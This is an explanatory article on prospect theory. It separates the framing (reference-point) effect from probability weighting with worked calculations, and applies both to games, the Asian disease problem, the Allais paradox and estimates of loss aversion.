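# Framing and probability weighting in prospect theory: how the two effects differ and what each predicts in games

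## The two effects and how each is written down

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in *Prospect Theory* (1979), is meant to describe how people choose when outcomes are uncertain, not to advise them. It departs from the standard theory of choice in two ways. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than valuing their total wealth, and they multiply those values by decision weights that differ from the probabilities. Engineers who study games, meaning situations in which each person's result depends on what other people do, call the first departure the framing effect and the second the weighting effect. A model can include either effect without the other, and its predictions can change a good deal depending on which one the modeller leaves out.

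### Expected utility and the two departures

The standard theory is expected utility. Take a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes x₁, x₂, … with their probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Find the utility u of each outcome, multiply it by the probability, and add up:

U = p₁u(W + x₁) + p₂u(W + x₂) + …

Here W is the wealth the person already has. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Prospect Theory*, a technical report with the same title as the later article, split the usual form of expected utility theory into three tenets. First, each outcome's utility is weighted by its probability. Second, utility depends on final wealth, not on changes in wealth. Third, u is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Concavity makes a person risk averse, meaning that they prefer a gamble's average payout for sure to the gamble itself. Someone who prefers the gamble is risk seeking.

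Work on games often simplifies further by treating utility as equal to the payoff. For example, *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (2026) writes expected utility as outcomes times probabilities, with no utility function. This baseline is risk-neutral, and the calculations below also use it because it is simple. Its drawback is that some of the caution attributed to prospect theory in such models could come from an ordinary concave utility for wealth.

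Each departure had been proposed separately before 1979. *Prospect Theory* credits Markowitz with defining utility on gains and losses, and notes that he kept the ordinary probabilities. It credits Edwards with replacing probabilities with more general weights. Kahneman and Tversky combined the two because they had observed choices that neither could explain alone.

### The value function

The value function v turns an outcome x into subjective value. The usual version has a separate power function on each side of the reference point r:

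v(x) = (x − r)^a, when x is at or above r

v(x) = −λ(r − x)^b, when x is below r

The reference point determines what counts as a loss. It is usually what the person owns now, but it can also be the outcome they had expected or what they owned before a recent change. *Prospect Theory* describes someone who has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now take either 1,000 for sure or an even chance of winning 2,000. If they have not yet come to terms with the loss, they see a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000, which makes them more likely to take the risk.

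The exponents a and b set the curvature of the value function. When they are below 1, each additional dollar matters less the further it is from r, so an increase in gains from $100 to $200 feels larger than one from $1,100 to $1,200. This makes the function concave for gains, which pushes people towards the sure thing, and convex for losses, which pushes them towards the gamble. When a and b both equal 1, the function is a straight line on each side of r.

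The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. With equal exponents and λ = 2, losing $10 hurts twice as much as winning $10 pleases. λ matters when an option's outcome can fall above or below r. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies every value by the same number, so it doesn't affect how the options rank.

Some applications of the theory to games don't use the full shape. The example function in *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (2025) is risk averse for gains but risk neutral for losses, so it leaves out the risk seeking that convexity over losses would produce. "With framing" can therefore mean different things in different models.

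### The weighting function

The weighting function w turns a probability into a decision weight, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this form for gains:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The formula for losses is the same, but with a separate parameter, δ, in place of γ. When the parameter is 1, the weight equals the probability. Values somewhat below 1 give an inverse-S curve, which overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. At γ = 0.61, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.13, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79. The weight equals the probability at roughly one third.

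Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different formula from axioms about preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

This curve always crosses the true probability at 1/e, about 37%, and α is its slope there. As α approaches 1, the curve straightens into ordinary probability. As α approaches 0, it flattens everywhere except near the ends, so the person hardly distinguishes one uncertain chance from another. With α = 0.65, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, about the same as under the previous formula, but a 95% chance gets 0.86, so the choice of formula matters most for near-certain outcomes. Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule to experimental data. The best combination used a power value function and one of Prelec's weighting functions.

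Very small probabilities are hard to fit with any smooth curve. *Prospect Theory* allows that people may either ignore a remote chance or give it too much weight, and the 1992 formula fits well only for probabilities between about 5% and 95%.

A decision weight also differs from a belief. Someone can know that a fair coin lands heads half the time and still choose as if heads carried a weight of 0.42. Applied papers blur this distinction. For example, *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning for Healthcare Metaverses* (2023) calls the transformed number a "subjective probability", the reading Kahneman and Tversky warned against. This matters in practice because better information can correct a mistaken belief, but a person whose beliefs are already accurate can still weight probabilities unevenly.

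### The 1992 parameters

The standard numbers come from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between risky prospects and sure amounts. They were paid a flat $25, whatever they chose. Fitted to each student separately, the model gave these medians:

| Parameter | What it controls | Median |
|---|---|---|
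| a and b | curvature for gains and for losses | 0.88 |
| λ | loss aversion | 2.25 |
| γ | weighting of chances to gain | 0.61 |
| δ | weighting of chances to lose | 0.69 |

These are rough summaries, and Tversky and Kahneman trusted the shapes of the curves more than the figures. In their data, the median student needed an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the formula gives about $274 when all the parameters are set to their medians.

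### Why the weights became cumulative

The 1979 rule weighted each probability separately. A prospect paying x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing had the value w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y). The rule can rank a plainly worse option above a better one.

Suppose ticket A gives a 20% chance of $100, and ticket B gives a 10% chance of $100 and a further 10% chance of $99. Nobody should prefer B, because A pays at least as much in every case (A "dominates" B). With the 1992 weights for gains and, for simplicity, a straight-line value function, a 20% chance has a weight of 0.261, so A is worth 26.1. A 10% chance has a weight of 0.186, so B is worth 0.186 × 100 + 0.186 × 99, or about 37. B gets the higher value because the weights of two 10% chances add up to more than the weight of one 20% chance.

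Kahneman and Tversky knew about this in 1979 and dealt with it by assuming that people spot and discard dominated options before any weighting begins. Some critics disliked this assumption, and a person could still prefer A to B and B to C when C dominated A. The rule was also hard to extend to prospects with many outcomes.

Tversky and Kahneman solved both problems in cumulative prospect theory, with a method that Quiggin and Schmeidler had developed in the 1980s. The function w now applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For gains, ranked from best to worst:

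weight of an outcome = w(chance of that outcome or better) − w(chance of something strictly better)

For losses, the count starts from the worst outcome and uses the probability of getting each outcome or a worse one. On ticket B, the $100 prize keeps its weight of 0.186, but the $99 prize gets only 0.261 − 0.186, or about 0.074. B is now worth 26.0, just below A, as it should be.

The new rule also changes which outcomes people overweight. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with the roll of a die. If the number is even, you receive that many dollars, and if it is odd, you pay that many. Each result has a probability of 0.167. With the 1992 parameters, the $6 win gets a weight of 0.239, the $4 win 0.097 and the $2 win 0.085. The $5 loss gets 0.231, and the smaller losses each get about half of that. The extra weight therefore goes to the best and worst results, and a middling result gets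 none merely for being unlikely.

People sometimes choose dominated options when the presentation hides the dominance. The original version of prospect theory can explain those choices, but the cumulative version cannot. The two versions hardly differ for simple prospects, and they agree exactly on any prospect with one gain and one loss if the same weighting function w applies to gains and losses.

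### One gamble, four calculations

A person can accept or decline a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $10. The reference point is the money the person has now.

With neither effect, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = $1. A person who goes by the average accepts.

With framing only, the $100 gain has a value of 100^0.88 = 57.5, and the $10 loss has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88 = −17.1. The total is 0.1 × 57.5 − 0.9 × 17.1 = −9.6. That is as bad as losing $5.20 for sure, so the person declines.

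With weighting only, the 10% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.186 and the 90% chance of losing gets 0.775. The total is 0.186 × 100 − 0.775 × 10, or about $10.90. The person accepts much more eagerly than before.

With both effects, the total is 0.186 × 57.5 − 0.775 × 17.1 = −2.5, which is as bad as a sure loss of about $1.13, so the person narrowly declines.

Loss aversion has the larger effect here, but only because of where the reference point is. Suppose the $10 is a stake that the person has already handed over and written off, but can still get back. Relative to that lower reference point, declining is a sure gain of $10, and the gamble is a 10% chance of gaining $110. Neither option involves a loss, so λ doesn't apply. With both effects included, the gamble scores 11.7 and the refund 7.6, so the person accepts the gamble, even though the cash outcomes are the same in both versions.

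### Why the two effects look alike

People often attribute a single choice to one effect when the other caused it, because either effect can make a person risk averse or risk seeking. The next table shows this for six prospects from the 1992 experiment. Each entry is the sure amount that is as good or as bad as the prospect.

| Prospect | Average payout | Framing only | Weighting only | Both | Students' median |
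|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $3.3 | $13.2 | $10.0 | $14 |
| 50% chance to win $100 | $50 | $45.5 | $42.1 | $37.4 | $36 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $94.3 | $79.3 | $76.9 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$3.3 | −$11.1 | −$8.3 | −$8 |
| 50% chance to lose $100 | −$50 | −$45.5 | −$45.4 | −$40.8 | −$42 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$94.3 | −$85.0 | −$83.1 | −$84 |

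Framing alone makes people avoid risk with every gain and seek it with every loss. Weighting alone has the same effect at even and high probabilities, but the opposite effect at low ones. For an even chance of losing $100, framing alone gives $45.5 and weighting alone gives $45.4, so a single choice there cannot show which effect is at work. The "both" column is close to the students' answers, but this is not an independent test because the parameters come from the same students.

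Leaving one effect out also distorts the estimate of the other. Students would take $36 for an even chance of $100, and a model without probability weighting can fit that figure if the exponent is lowered from 0.88 to 0.68. But the two explanations give different predictions at low probabilities. With an exponent of 0.68 and no weighting, a 5% chance of $100 would be worth $1.20, whereas the students' median was $14.

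This is why Kahneman and Tversky argued that lotteries and insurance exist in spite of the value function. Its shape makes both unattractive, so people must overweight small chances enough to overcome that. A person prefers a chance p of winning x to receiving its average payout px for certain when w(p) exceeds v(px)/v(x). At the 1992 parameters, that holds up to a probability of about 24%, and the students' median price for a 25% chance of $100 was exactly $25. Of the 25 students, 22 were risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. Small stakes do not seem to explain this pattern. In experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata, which Tversky and Kahneman discuss, students in Beijing could earn about three times their monthly income, and even at the highest stakes they valued a 5% chance at three times its average payout.

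The two effects may share a psychological root. In Rablen's (2023) model, loss aversion is a necessary condition for both risk aversion and the inverse-S weighting function. Even so, a modeller can include either effect without the other, and the two predict different choices.

### Two meanings of "framing"

Psychologists use "framing" for the way someone describes a problem. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, a framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to different choices. The person first frames the options by forming a picture of them, then evaluates that picture according to the value function v and the weighting function w. Tversky and Kahneman add that no formal theory of the first step exists.

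Engineers who write about games use "framing" in a narrower sense. In *Prospect Pricing in Cognitive Radio Networks*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2015) reduce prospect theory to a "Probability Weighting Effect" and a "Framing Effect". By framing they mean only that people count each payoff as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, which doesn't require any rewording of the choice. Their model includes weighting and leaves framing for later work. *Stochastic Games for Smart Grid Energy Management with Prospect Prosumers* (2016) uses the same two labels.

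Both meanings appear in *Towards a Consumer-Centric Grid* (Saad, Glass and colleagues, 2015). In its example of verbal framing, a power company writes to a customer whose monthly bill is $450. One letter starts from a bill of $500 and offers a sure credit of $50 or an even chance of a $100 credit. The other starts from $400 and offers a sure charge of $50 or an even chance of a $100 charge. Both letters offer the same choice between paying $450 for certain and an even chance of paying $400 or $500. Saad and colleagues expect most people to take the sure credit in the first case and to gamble in the second, because the wording moves the reference point.

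Their illustration of the engineers' framing effect is weaker. They write that saving $10 a month means little to a rich customer and a lot to a poor one. This is true, but a concave utility for wealth also predicts it, without a reference point.

The two meanings overlap but are not the same. For the person who had just lost 2,000, the reference point shifted but the wording did not change. Wording can also change choices without shifting the reference point. In one game from *Prospect Theory*, players have a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and they must choose beforehand whether they would then take 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. Of 141 people, 78% chose the 3,000. Over the whole game, the options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and when Kahneman and Tversky offered those odds directly, most people chose the 4,000. The two-stage description changed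 how people saw the probabilities, but they still saw the outcomes as gains. It is clearest to use "framing effect" for valuing outcomes from a reference point and "verbal framing" for changes of wording.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A pure strategy is a plan to take one particular action. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane can each keep to their left or to their right, and they pass safely if both do the same. "Both keep left" is a Nash equilibrium, because neither driver gains by switching alone, and so is "both keep right". A penalty kick has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the striker shoots, and the striker wants to shoot to the other side. Its equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player picks a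 side at random with set probabilities, one half each if the sides are equally good.

In a game, the framing effect applies to the payoffs, which each player values relative to their own reference point. The weighting effect applies to the probabilities, including those in other players' mixed strategies. The modeller chooses which probabilities players distort. In *Integrating Energy Storage into the Smart Grid* (2014), for example, players distort the probabilities of their opponents' actions but not of their own.

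Neither effect can remove an equilibrium like the one between the drivers. Every payoff there is certain, and w does not change a probability of 1. A value function with a fixed reference point always ranks a higher payoff above a lower one, so a driver who had no reason to switch before still has none. The effects matter when players randomise, when chance affects the payoffs, or when the reference point depends on what the players do. Saad and colleagues note that in some games the choice of reference point can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

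## The disease problem: a choice that turns on the reference point

The reference point can change a choice even when there are no other players. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. The students then chose between two programmes for fighting it.

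One group of 152 students read about lives saved. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read about deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

| Version | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
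|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% (A) | 28% (B) |
| Deaths | 22% (C) | 78% (D) |

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. All four save 200 people on average, so someone who goes by the average has no preference. Expected utility allows a preference for either the sure option or the gamble, but it must be the same in both versions. Most respondents chose the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They also mention a study by Eraker and Sox, in which several hundred clinic patients chose between hypothetical drug treatments. Most patients avoided risk when the outcomes were described positively, for example as longer life expectancy, and took risks when they were described negatively.

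### Where the reversal comes from

On the prospect theory account, the word "saved" leads people to count from the outcome in which all 600 die, so every survivor is a gain. The word "die" leads them to count from the outcome in which everyone lives, so every death is a loss. With the 1992 value function and undistorted probabilities, the four programmes come out as follows:

A: 200^0.88 = 105.9

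B: ⅓ × 600^0.88 = 92.8

C: −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5

D: −2.25 × ⅔ × 600^0.88 = −417.7

The curvature of the value function alone explains both preferences. Saving 200 people is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so the certain option A beats the gamble B. Similarly, 400 deaths are more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble D beats the certain option C. Loss aversion plays no part, because its coefficient of 2.25 multiplies the values of both C and D.

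Probability weighting hardly matters in the lives-saved version, where a one-in-three chance gets a weight of 0.336. It matters more in the deaths version, where the gamble is a two-in-three chance of a loss and the curve for losses gives that chance a weight of only 0.564. The next table shows how many lives saved for certain would be as good as the gamble, and how many certain deaths would be as bad.

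| Version | Sure option | Gamble, framing only | Gamble, weighting only | Gamble, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | 172 | 202 | 174 |
| Deaths | 400 dead | 378 | 338 | 313 |

In the deaths version, weighting adds more to the gamble's appeal than curvature does. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman partly attributed the preference for the gamble to weighting. But weighting cannot produce the reversal without a change of reference point. The table's figure of 338 uses the weighting curve for losses, which assumes that the person already sees deaths as losses. Someone who counted survivors in both versions would value the gamble at 202 both times and would have no reason to switch.

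Framing and probability weighting are easier to tell apart at lower probabilities. Suppose people choose between saving 30 people for certain and a 5% chance of saving all 600. With framing alone, the gamble is worth 20 lives saved for certain, so people should take the sure option. Adding weighting raises that to 60, so they should gamble. In the matching choice, between 30 certain deaths and a 5% chance that all 600 die, the gamble is as bad as 20 certain deaths with framing alone and 50 with both effects, so adding weighting should lead people to reject it. A model with both effects therefore predicts that the usual pattern reverses when the probabilities are small.

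Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that the framing effect doesn't flip at low probabilities. A 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger and two colleagues found no flip either, and only partial support for the model that combines framing with probability weighting. This is a problem for cumulative prospect theory, since the students who priced money gambles in 1992 did switch between seeking and avoiding risk as the odds changed. For problems like the disease one, framing alone seems to predict the direction of choice better than the full theory.

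### How well the result holds up

The difference between the two versions is easy to reproduce. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues ran the problem in 36 samples, with 6,344 people in total, for their 2014 paper *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They replaced the United States with the name of each country. The effect size was 0.60 standard deviations. Kühberger translates an effect that large into a rise from 36% to 64% in the share of people making a given choice.

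An even larger test took place between March and May 2020, during a real outbreak. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found an effect of 0.69, which varied substantially between countries. The effect was only slightly larger among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. The sample was far from representative, as the researchers recruited through social media and nearly three-quarters of the participants were women.

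Later studies give less support to the opposite majorities found in 1981. In the 1999 meta-analysis, 63% of choices were for the sure gain and 41% for the sure loss, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 US adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, they gambled in 23.8% of the choices about gains and 47.5% of the choices about losses. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts that they would gamble in more than half of the choices about losses.

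Tversky and Kahneman gave each version to a different group, so they did not observe anyone reversing a preference. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen both A and D, because 72% and 78% add up to 150%, which is 50 points over 100%. The same calculation for DeKay's standard wording gives a minimum of only 24%. DeKay warns against applying results from separate groups to individuals.

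Giving both versions to the same people would show who switches, but they could also notice that the options match and answer consistently for that reason. Kühberger lists this design choice among many variations that researchers have compared. Most of these variations changed the size of the effect, but it did not disappear.

Another doubt is that the choices are hypothetical. Researchers can test the pattern with real money by giving people $6 and offering them a sure loss of $4 or a two-in-three chance of losing it all. The matching gain version offers $2 for sure or a one-in-three chance of $6. When Kühberger and his colleagues varied the size of the payoffs and whether they were real, they found the usual pattern only for larger payoffs. With small ones, people gambled in both versions.

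### Is it really the reference point?

The most serious objection is that readers may not take the two versions to mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which makes A better than B on average. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400, which makes C worse than D. Someone who maximised the expected number of survivors would then choose A and D without using a reference point. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, is among those who question whether the sure options are equivalent.

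One way to test this is to spell out both halves of every option, so that A becomes "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". Most earlier studies that did this found no remaining effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison. DeKay had 477, of whom 25.0% chose the gamble in the gain version and 34.9% in the loss version. In his data, completing the descriptions removed more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

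DeKay also shows that people's choices depend on which half of each option is described. People gambled 11.3% of the time when the gain version gave only the good half of the sure option and the bad half of the gamble. They gambled 82.3% of the time when the loss version gave only the bad half of the sure option and the good half of the gamble. Swapping the omissions reversed the effect, and people gambled 62.0% of the time in the gain version and 20.7% in the loss version. Prospect theory can't explain this pattern because it has no rule for what people infer from a missing half.

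Other theories explain these results better. In fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the numbers to their gist. A becomes "some people are saved" and B becomes "some people are saved or nobody is", so A looks better. When the options are described in terms of deaths, "some people die" looks worse than "some people die or nobody does". The theory explains most of the results when parts of the descriptions are left out, but it predicts no framing effect when the descriptions are complete.

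Only one account DeKay tested also explains the leftover effect. In that account, people respond to how positive or negative each description sounds, and "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". He estimated the size of that difference from his own data, but the same estimate also fit two earlier samples. This account is therefore a strong alternative to the value function for this problem.

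A related objection is that a choice of words gives the listener information. Kühberger cites work by Sher and McKenzie on how people choose descriptions. A speaker who calls a glass half full suggests it was expected to be emptier, and one who says 200 people will be saved suggests this is a good result. Responding to such a hint can be sensible. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, argues that a reference point conveyed this way is unrelated to the one in prospect theory, which describes how an individual values outcomes and leaves out the interaction between speaker and listener.

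Experiments with animals avoid the language problem. In an experiment by Marsh and Kacelnik that Kühberger describes, starlings learned to expect either one pellet of food or seven. They then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Every outcome was better than the first group expected and worse than the second group expected. The birds showed a framing effect comparable to the human one. This is good evidence that a change of reference point can alter risk-taking without any change of wording, though it doesn't establish what the students were doing in 1981.

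### Measuring loss aversion

The disease problem therefore reveals nothing about λ. Measuring it takes a gamble that mixes gains and losses. Find a chance p of winning x and a chance 1 − p of losing y that a person finds exactly as good as no gamble at all. The value of the gain then equals the value of the loss, which gives

λ = w⁺(p)x^a / (w⁻(1 − p)y^b)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses.

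The estimate of loss aversion, λ, depends on which other effects the researcher includes. The median student in the 1992 study wanted a chance to win $202 to offset an equal chance of losing $100. With a straight-line value function and no probability weighting, that gives a λ of 2.02. Adding the study's estimate of curvature lowers λ to 1.86, and adding its probability weighting as well lowers it to 1.72. So if a researcher leaves out probability weighting, the estimate of loss aversion can include some of the caution that weighting causes.

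Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of λ, the loss aversion coefficient, from 150 articles. They put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The widely cited 1992 estimate of 2.25 is therefore probably somewhat high, though people clearly weigh losses more heavily than gains on average.

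Estimates vary widely around that average. In the working paper of the same title, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) report raw estimates from 0.04 to 23.46. Some of this variation is between people. In the 85 cases that gave both a mean and a median across individuals, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people with very high values pulled the means up. For a typical person, 1.7 looks like a better guess than 2.25.

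Estimates were higher in field experiments than in laboratory ones, and higher in the general population than among university students. But all the design features that Brown and colleagues recorded accounted for only 14.4% of the variation between observations. Unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones, which could be a sign of selective publication, but the difference was too uncertain to be sure.

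Two earlier meta-analyses found less loss aversion. Neumann and Böckenholt looked at consumers choosing between brands and estimated λ at 1.49, or 1.73 after accounting for differences between the studies. Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data from several experiments with mixed gambles and got 1.31. If we ignore curvature and weighting, someone with a λ of 1.31 needs a chance of winning $131 to accept an equal chance of losing $100, while someone with a λ of 1.955 needs $196.

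A single λ also probably doesn't hold for all stakes. If the exponents a and b differ, a loss of x weighs λx^(b − a) times as much as a gain of x, so the ratio depends on x. Take a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and λ = 2. A loss of $1 weighs twice as much as a gain of $1, but the ratio falls to 1.26 at $100 and almost exactly 1 at $1,000. This person would show strong loss aversion in an experiment with $1 stakes and little or none in one with $1,000 stakes. The value of λ also depends on the unit of money, because the same preferences measured in cents would give a λ of 3.17.

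Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming equal exponents, as they did for 190 of the collection's 302 power-function estimates. This makes λ well defined, but it also means assuming in advance that λ doesn't depend on the stakes. An estimate from bets of a few dollars is weak evidence about decisions involving thousands.

### Which reference point?

λ would matter in the disease problem if people started from somewhere else. Suppose they take the sure option as their reference point, so that 200 survivors counts as zero. The gamble then offers a one-in-three chance of 400 extra survivors and a two-in-three chance of 200 extra deaths. With framing only, its value is ⅓ × 194.9 − ⅔ × 2.25 × 105.9, or about −94, so these people choose the sure option however the question is worded.

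Other reference points are just as plausible. The story gives an expected death toll of 600, and a person who uses that figure as the reference point sees only gains in both versions and avoids the gamble both times. A person who compares outcomes with the present, when nobody has died, sees only losses and gambles both times. Only people whose reference point changes with the wording reverse their choice. A population with all three types would show a shift between the versions without opposite majorities, which is what DeKay found, although his results fit other explanations too.

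Prospect theory has no rule for predicting which type a person will be. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the reference point is usually a state someone has adapted to, but that social norms, expectations and hopes can also set it. This gives a modeller a good deal of freedom, because a choice that contradicts the theory under one reference point may fit it under another. The theory is easier to test when something other than the choice indicates the reference point, as the training did for the starlings.

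In Tversky and Kahneman's example of a day at the races, the choice depends on the reference point. A gambler has lost $140 and is considering a final $10 bet that would win $140. At fair odds, the chance of winning is one in fifteen. If the gambler counts from the money left in their pocket, framing alone gives the bet a value of about −10.8, compared with 0 for stopping, so they go home. If they count from what they had that morning, stopping means accepting a loss of $140, worth −174.1, while the bet is worth −172.7 because it offers a chance to break even, so they place it. Tversky and Kahneman note that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, which fits the second reference point.

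## The Allais problem: a choice that turns on probability weights

The disease problem changes the reference point while keeping the odds the same. In the Allais problem, every outcome is a gain and the two choices differ only in their probabilities. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed it in 1953 as a counterexample to expected utility, with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. In their 1979 article, Kahneman and Tversky used smaller sums, in Israeli pounds, and gave 72 students and faculty members two hypothetical choices. The median family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

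| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Choice 2 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% |

Choice 2 is choice 1 with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Under expected utility, removing something that both options share cannot change which one is better. Yet most people took the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2. The same people answered both questions, and 61% made both of these choices, so the reversal occurred within individuals, not just between groups.

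People give extra weight to an outcome that is certain, which Kahneman and Tversky called the certainty effect. The 1977 version of *Prospect Theory* shows it with other amounts. Most respondents preferred 750 for certain to a 95% chance of 850, but they preferred a 50% chance of 850 to a 55% chance of 750. The probabilities differ by five percentage points in both choices. Many people stand by their answers to Allais's own problems even after someone shows them that those answers conflict with expected utility.

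### Why no value function fits both choices

Suppose people use the true probabilities and some value function v with one fixed reference point. Set the value of receiving nothing to zero. Preferring the sure 2,400 in choice 1 means that

v(2400) > 0.33v(2500) + 0.66v(2400)

Subtracting 0.66v(2400) from both sides gives

0.34v(2400) > 0.33v(2500)

But preferring the 2,500 prize in choice 2 means that

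0.33v(2500) > 0.34v(2400)

These two inequalities can't both be true. Moving the reference point doesn't remove the contradiction, as long as it is the same in both choices. Receiving nothing may then have a value other than zero, but this only adds 0.01v(0) to the 2,500 side of each inequality. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of v, so neither curvature nor loss aversion can remove the contradiction either.

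### What the weights have to do

In cumulative prospect theory, the 2,500 prize in choice 1 gets a weight of w(0.33), and the 2,400 prize in the same gamble gets w(0.99) − w(0.33). The two majority choices then require

[1 − w(0.99) + w(0.33)]v(2400) > w(0.33)v(2500) > w(0.34)v(2400)

Comparing the two ends gives the property that w must have:

1 − w(0.99) > w(0.34) − w(0.33)

Going from 99% to certainty has to add more weight than going from 33% to 34%. An inverse-S curve does this because it is steep near certainty and fairly flat in the middle. With the 1992 parameter for gains, the last percentage point adds 0.088, about 17 times the 0.005 added between 33% and 34%.

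This property is necessary but not sufficient, because the prizes matter too. With the same weights, the ratio of v(2500) to v(2400) must be between 1.016 and 1.265. The 1992 value function gives a ratio of 1.037. If the top prize were much larger, the model would predict the gamble in both choices.

The 1979 rule, which weights each probability separately, needs a slightly different condition: w(0.66) + w(0.34) must be less than 1. Kahneman and Tversky called this subcertainty. The 1992 curve gives a sum of 0.85.

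The next table shows the sure amount worth as much as each option, with the reference point at zero. In choice 1, people should take the sure 2,400 if the gamble is worth less than that.

| Model | Gamble in choice 1 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | Predicts both majorities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 2,409 | 816 | 825 | No |
| Framing only | 2,406 | 704 | 709 | No |
| Weighting only | 2,221 | 815 | 836 | Yes |
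| Both | 2,193 | 703 | 720 | Yes |

### A reference point that moves

The proof leaves framing one way out, which is for the reference point to change between the choices. In choice 1, people could come to think of the sure 2,400 as already theirs. The gamble then offers a 33% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of losing 2,400. With the 1992 value function and true probabilities, its value is

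0.33 × 57.5 − 0.01 × 2.25 × 943.2 = −2.2

Keeping the 2,400 has a value of zero and the gamble has a negative value, so people keep the 2,400. Choice 2 has no sure amount to serve as a reference point. If people measure outcomes from zero there, framing alone favours the 2,500 prize, as the table shows. A change in reference point can therefore produce the Allais pattern without probability weighting.

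The result in choice 1 holds only if the loss aversion coefficient λ is large enough. With a value function exponent of 0.88, λ has to be above 2.01, slightly more than the pooled estimate of 1.955. It only has to be above 1.375 if the value function is a straight line.

Two other results from the 1977 report are harder to explain this way. In one, the great majority of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 750. If the sure loss had become their reference point, the gamble would have meant a 20% chance of ending up 750 better off and an 80% chance of ending up 250 worse off. With framing alone, the gamble has a value of −164, so they should have accepted the sure loss. The explanation could still hold if people get used to sure gains more readily than to sure losses, but this needs separate evidence.

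The other result involves no sure amounts. Most people preferred a 90% chance of 1,000 to a 45% chance of 2,000, but they preferred a 0.1% chance of 2,000 to a 0.2% chance of 1,000. Here, probability weighting at least shifts preferences in the observed direction, toward the 2,000 prize at the smaller probabilities. On the 1992 curve, the 45% chance gets 56% of the weight of the 90% chance, while the 0.1% chance gets 66% of the weight of the 0.2% chance. But the 1992 parameters still predict a narrow preference for the 2,000 prize in both choices.

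A direct test would keep the reference point the same in both choices. Researchers could give everyone 2,400 before either choice and describe the outcomes as changes from that amount. In choice 1, people could keep the money or accept a 33% chance of gaining 100 with a 1% chance of losing 2,400. In choice 2, one option would be a 66% chance of losing the 2,400, and the other a 67% chance of losing it with a 33% chance of gaining 100. If people measure outcomes from 2,400 both times, framing alone predicts the cautious option in both choices, while the 1992 model with both effects still predicts a switch. A switch would therefore suggest that weighting causes the reversal, and if people no longer switched, the reference point would be the more likely cause. It would be difficult to make sure that people treat the 2,400 as their own.

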